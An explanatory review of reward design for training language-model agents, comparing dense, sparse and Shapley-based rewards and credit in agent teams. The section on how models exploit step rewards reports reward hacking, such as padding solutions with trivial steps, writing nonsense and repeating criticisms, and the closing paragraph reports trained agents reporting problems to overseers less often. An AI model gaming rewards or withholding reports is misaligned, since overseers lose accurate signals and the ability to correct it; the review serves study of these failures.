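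Researchers have returned to step rewards partly because agents now work through long tasks with many tool calls. *RSPO* (2026) reports that training such agents on outcomes alone is often slow, but warns that step rewards may conflict with the outcome. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that this depends on the total step reward that follows an action, rather than the score of the step itself. Step rewards are guaranteed not to conflict with the outcome if every action with the highest total is also best for the outcome. The guarantee is lost even if a bad action only ties with a good one for the highest total.

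### Four rewards for planning a trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning* compares dense and sparse rewards in a controlled experiment. It uses TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which an agent uses six search tools to look up flights, hotels and other details, then writes an itinerary. The itinerary succeeds only if it passes every common-sense check, such as containing no invented details, and meets every hard constraint, such as the budget.

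The study compared four rewards, all based on the finished plan:

- **Dense:** credit for the share of checks passed in each set, plus credit for passing a whole set and for overall success.
- **Semi-sparse:** one point for passing all the common-sense checks, one for meeting all the hard constraints and one for overall success.
- **Success-only:** one point if the plan passes everything.
- **Dense-to-sparse:** the dense reward at first, changing to success-only during training.

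For example, a sensible plan that goes over budget earns one point from the semi-sparse reward and nothing from the success-only reward. For each model size, the researchers used the same starting model, 1,000 training requests and settings for all four rewards. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
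| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Success-only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Dense-to-sparse | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The paper concludes that small models need staged guidance, that the largest does best with the dense reward, and that outcome-only feedback is insufficient for long tasks. The last conclusion is too strong, because the success-only reward at least tripled the success rate at every size and finished within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best reward. With 1,000 test requests, the difference between two rewards' success rates has a standard error of about 2 points, and variation between training runs would add to that.

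The clearest difference is at 7 billion parameters, where the dense reward beat the dense-to-sparse schedule by 5.8 points. Removing partial credit therefore did not help the model most able to succeed without it, although the argument for such schedules in games would lead us to expect that it would. This is possibly because the partial credit here does little harm. A plan that passes every check earns the maximum from all four rewards, so an agent that can write such a plan gains no reward by writing one that fails some checks.

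The dense reward improved partial results more than complete success. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with it passed all the common-sense checks 87.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent for the model rewarded only for success. On complete plans, it led by only 1.9 percentage points.

The choice of algorithm could matter more than the reward. Replacing GRPO with ARPO, which explores extra branches where the model is uncertain, raised the smallest model's success rate from 30.1 to 37.5 per cent with the semi-sparse reward. The same change lowered the largest model's success rate from 62.8 to 58.3 per cent with the dense reward. This fits the idea that weaker models need more help with exploration.

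### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

The researchers also tested the models on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search engine as the only tool. The table gives average accuracy.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
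| Success-only | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Dense-to-sparse | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

The dense reward made the largest model the best at travel planning but the worst at answering questions, where its score fell 5.2 points from where it started. The paper's explanation is that overly dense rewards fit the model too closely to travel planning. But the success-only reward also lowered this model's question-answering score, by 3.2 points, and the smallest model answered questions better after training with the dense reward than with the success-only reward, so density alone can't explain the pattern. The semi-sparse reward was the most consistent, ranking first or second at every model size.

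These results cover models of up to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the other tasks were all question answering. The study also doesn't test rewards for individual tool calls, because its rewards depend only on the finished plan.

### Putting missing paragraphs back

In the second comparison, the effect of a sparse reward depended on the model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from long documents, shuffled them, and had the model work out which paragraph belonged in each gap. They wanted to make it better at using long texts in general without needing people to write questions and answers.

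The dense reward was the share of paragraphs the model put in the right place, provided that it used each paragraph exactly once. The sparse reward was 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise. If a model swaps two of eight paragraphs, it earns 0.75 from the dense reward and 0 from the sparse one.

The difference between the rewards grows with the number of gaps. With two gaps the rewards are identical, because any order that isn't perfect puts both paragraphs in the wrong place. With eight, a random order has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being perfect, but it earns an average of 0.125 from the dense reward. Training started with two gaps and increased to eight, so the models had trained on easier documents before they reached the hardest ones.

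Xiao and colleagues then tested the models on RULER, a separate set of long-text tasks. For LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, sparse and dense rewards gave similar scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, the sparse reward gave much worse scores than the dense one. The researchers suspect that perfect answers were too rare for stable training, but they did not test this explanation. The models are almost the same size, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A sparse reward that works for one model may not work for another.

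### Spreading one reward over a text

Another approach is to divide the final reward among the parts of a text without changing the total. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a group's earnings among its members. It applies them to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences gives each finished text a single score.

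The method splits a text into N units, such as phrases or sentences. For any set S of these units, v(S) is the reward model's score for the text with all the other units blanked out. The credit for unit i is the average amount it adds, over every order in which the units could be put in:

SVᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit i. Suppose a text has two phrases, A and B. A alone scores 1, B alone scores 2 and the two together score 5. A adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 2. B adds 2 or 4, so its credit is 3. The model receives each phrase's credit at the end of that phrase.

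The credits always add up to the score of the whole text, here 5. Without discounting, every finished text therefore has the same return as before, and the best policy stays the same. Like potential-based shaping, the method changes the timing of the reward but not how finished texts rank. A designer can also give a fraction α of the reward as credits and the rest at the end.

The method depends on several conditions:

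- **No discounting.** With a discount factor below 1, earlier credits would count for more, and the totals would no longer match.
- **A judge that can score incomplete texts.** Cao and colleagues note that this may rule out programs that check only the final answer. If the score depends only on the last line of a proof, the last line gets all the credit and the reward is as sparse as before.
- **Learning from the whole return.** An early phrase's credit depends on what comes later, but many algorithms judge a choice only by the rewards that follow it. Suppose the model could replace B with C, which scores 5 alone but only 4.5 after A. C's own credit would be 4.25, compared with 3 for B, although the whole text would be worse. The missing value comes out of A's credit, which an algorithm that looks only forward would ignore.

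Exact Shapley values also require a score for every possible set of units, about a million sets for 20 units. Cao and colleagues group related units and use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of N.

They compared the method with two baselines, one that gave a single final reward and one that spread the same reward evenly over all tokens, using five runs of each. The table gives the reward model's average scores on test prompts.

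| Task | Final reward only | Spread evenly | Shapley credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the reward evenly gives feedback at every token, but it helped little with summaries and made results on instructions worse, so most of the benefit came from crediting the right tokens. Other language models, acting as judges, preferred the Shapley-trained model to the one trained with only a final reward in 61.2 per cent of comparisons for summaries and 56.3 per cent for instructions. These preferences are better evidence of quality than the scores, because training directly maximised the scores.

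### How models exploit step rewards

Language models can also learn to collect progress rewards without making progress. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models earned step rewards by writing nonsense or adding unnecessary steps. It reduced the problem by clipping the rewards and limiting their total, so that a model couldn't keep increasing its reward by writing more.

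In *ScalePRM* (2025), 40 per cent of one reward came from the average score of the steps and 60 per cent from a verdict on the solution. Early in training, the model took 19 steps on one problem. Later it took 39 on the same problem, because it had started to split simple additions into several parts. Adding easy steps can raise the average, and so the reward. For example, if a judge accepts 16 of 19 steps, the average is 0.84. Adding 20 trivial correct steps raises it to 0.92 without fixing any of the three mistakes.

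Correcting for length can make a model write too few steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) compared each response's step rewards with an average that put longer solutions at a disadvantage, and the model learned to write one enormous step. In other runs, it wrote no real steps. The process reward model gave this meaningless text a high score because it scored each step without information about whether anything useful would follow. In a run with doubled process rewards, reward and accuracy collapsed at training step 365.

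The same thing can happen when the task is to criticise other models' answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned process rewards when its criticisms matched ones written by people. Late in training, it repeated the same criticisms, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Recording the two rewards separately made the problem visible. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first.

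These cases show that step rewards are easy to exploit, but a learned judge is part of the problem in each. ScalePRM also trained a model with a learned judge that scored whole solutions, and that run improved smoothly until step 400, then suddenly collapsed. Automatic checks of the outcome can fail too. Zarov and colleagues had problems such as reward hacking and incomplete instructions with nearly all the public training tasks they used for Avalon-M1.

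### Teams of language models

Few studies compare a team outcome reward with individual rewards for language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes several methods that give every agent the same team reward and notes that one of them doesn't directly address free riding. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents a persistent problem.

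*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the closest tests. Its method gives each agent a version of the difference reward that includes the agent's effect on those that act after it. The paper compares this individual credit with shared credit, where every agent receives the team's result. In one test, four small models answered science questions in turn. When the models were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, the average final reward was 0.91 with individual credit and 0.84 with shared credit. When they were rewarded for individual correctness, shared credit did slightly better, at 0.92 compared with 0.90. The test used only ten questions, and the margins of error overlap in both cases.

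In a second test, four agents (a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser) wrote programs together. Individual credit sped up learning, but the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, and a single task accounted for 81 per cent of the average gain. In both tests the individual credit was based on the team's outcome, so neither measured the effect of also rewarding each agent for its own steps.

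Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, rewarded individual steps, using a stronger model as a coach to score every action from 0 to 10. If one agent failed because a file was missing, the coach marked down the teammate that should have made it. The success rate of a three-agent data-science team rose from 50 to 67 per cent, then fell to 58 per cent with more training. The later losses were all on tasks that involved sorting items into categories, which the coach had been scoring lower than tasks that involved predicting numbers. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference. But successes on the sorting tasks fell only from 9 in 16 attempts to 7, in a single training run, so the drop could easily be chance. The study also compared the trained teams with untrained ones rather than with teams rewarded only for outcomes.

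Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined both kinds of reward in *Stronger-MAS*. In a coding team, both agents earned the share of tests that the program passed. The coder was also rewarded for its own code, and the tester for writing tests that a known correct program would pass. On a separate route-planning task, two agents trained together solved 96 per cent of problems, while agents trained alone and then paired solved 16 per cent. Swapping the roles of the jointly trained agents cut their success to 6 per cent, so they had learned to specialise. The main comparisons kept the reward the same, so they don't show how much the individual rewards contributed.

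Zarov and colleagues used a team reward that was often far from sparse. Many tasks gave reward as work progressed, for example according to the share of software tests passed, so a team still received some reward if time ran out. The share of attempts in which the teams reviewed each other's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

In two of three simulated emergencies, agents became less likely to report problems to the people overseeing them, though they still refused to take harmful actions themselves. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.
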